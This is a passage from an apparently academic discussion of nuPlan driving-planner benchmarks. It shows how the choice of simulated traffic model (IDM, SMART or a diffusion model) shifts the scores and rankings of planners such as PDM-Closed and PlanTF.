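nuPlan's reactive cars follow the centre line of their lane and adjust their speed to what is in front of them. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the benchmark, uses the IDM formula for this. Once the ego vehicle has moved into a lane, an IDM car behind it will brake. A real driver might close the gap before the ego vehicle gets there, or make room when it switches on its indicator. A good score with IDM traffic shows that a planner can use a reaction that exists in the simulator. It doesn't show how often human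 drivers would react that way.

Replaying the human driver's recorded path shows how unrealistic IDM traffic can be. Yu and colleagues list a score of 93.68 for that path on Val14 when the other cars also replay the recording, and 81.24 when IDM drives them. The score drops because the path stays the same while the other cars no longer do what the human was responding to.

Learned traffic models should come closer to human behaviour, but which planner scores better depends on the model used. PlanTF is a planner that imitates recorded driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with a diffusion model, which generates motion by removing noise in steps, and Distelzweig and colleagues replace them with SMART. The scores on Test14-hard are as follows.

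| Who drives the other cars | PDM-Closed | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.19 | 60.34 |
| SMART | 73.99 | 57.50 |
| Diffusion model | 67.33 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed wins by 16 points in SMART traffic and loses by 6 in the diffusion model's traffic. Both models learned from human driving, so calling one realistic is no reason to trust its result over the other's. The recorded human path scores 85.85 with the diffusion model and 68.80 with IDM, which suggests the diffusion model's cars behave more like the original traffic than IDM's do. But a planner that imitates the recorded driver would also score better with a model that keeps the other cars close to their recorded paths, whether or not those cars react correctly.

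The traffic model affects lane-change scores especially strongly. SPDM's score falls from 84.07 with IDM to 63.40 with SMART, and BIBeR's from 81.17 to 70.03. SPDM's drop is almost twice as large, so IDM traffic probably hides part of what a planner gains by modelling reactions. INTERACT's reported scores all come from IDM traffic. Its advantage on lane changes could be larger with more human-like drivers, or smaller if those drivers yield less often than SMART predicts.

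nuPlan's designers chose not to model the reactions of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to predict. The benchmark's closed-loop scores therefore provide no evidence on whether conditioning forecasts on the ego vehicle's plan would help the vehicle drive among pedestrians.
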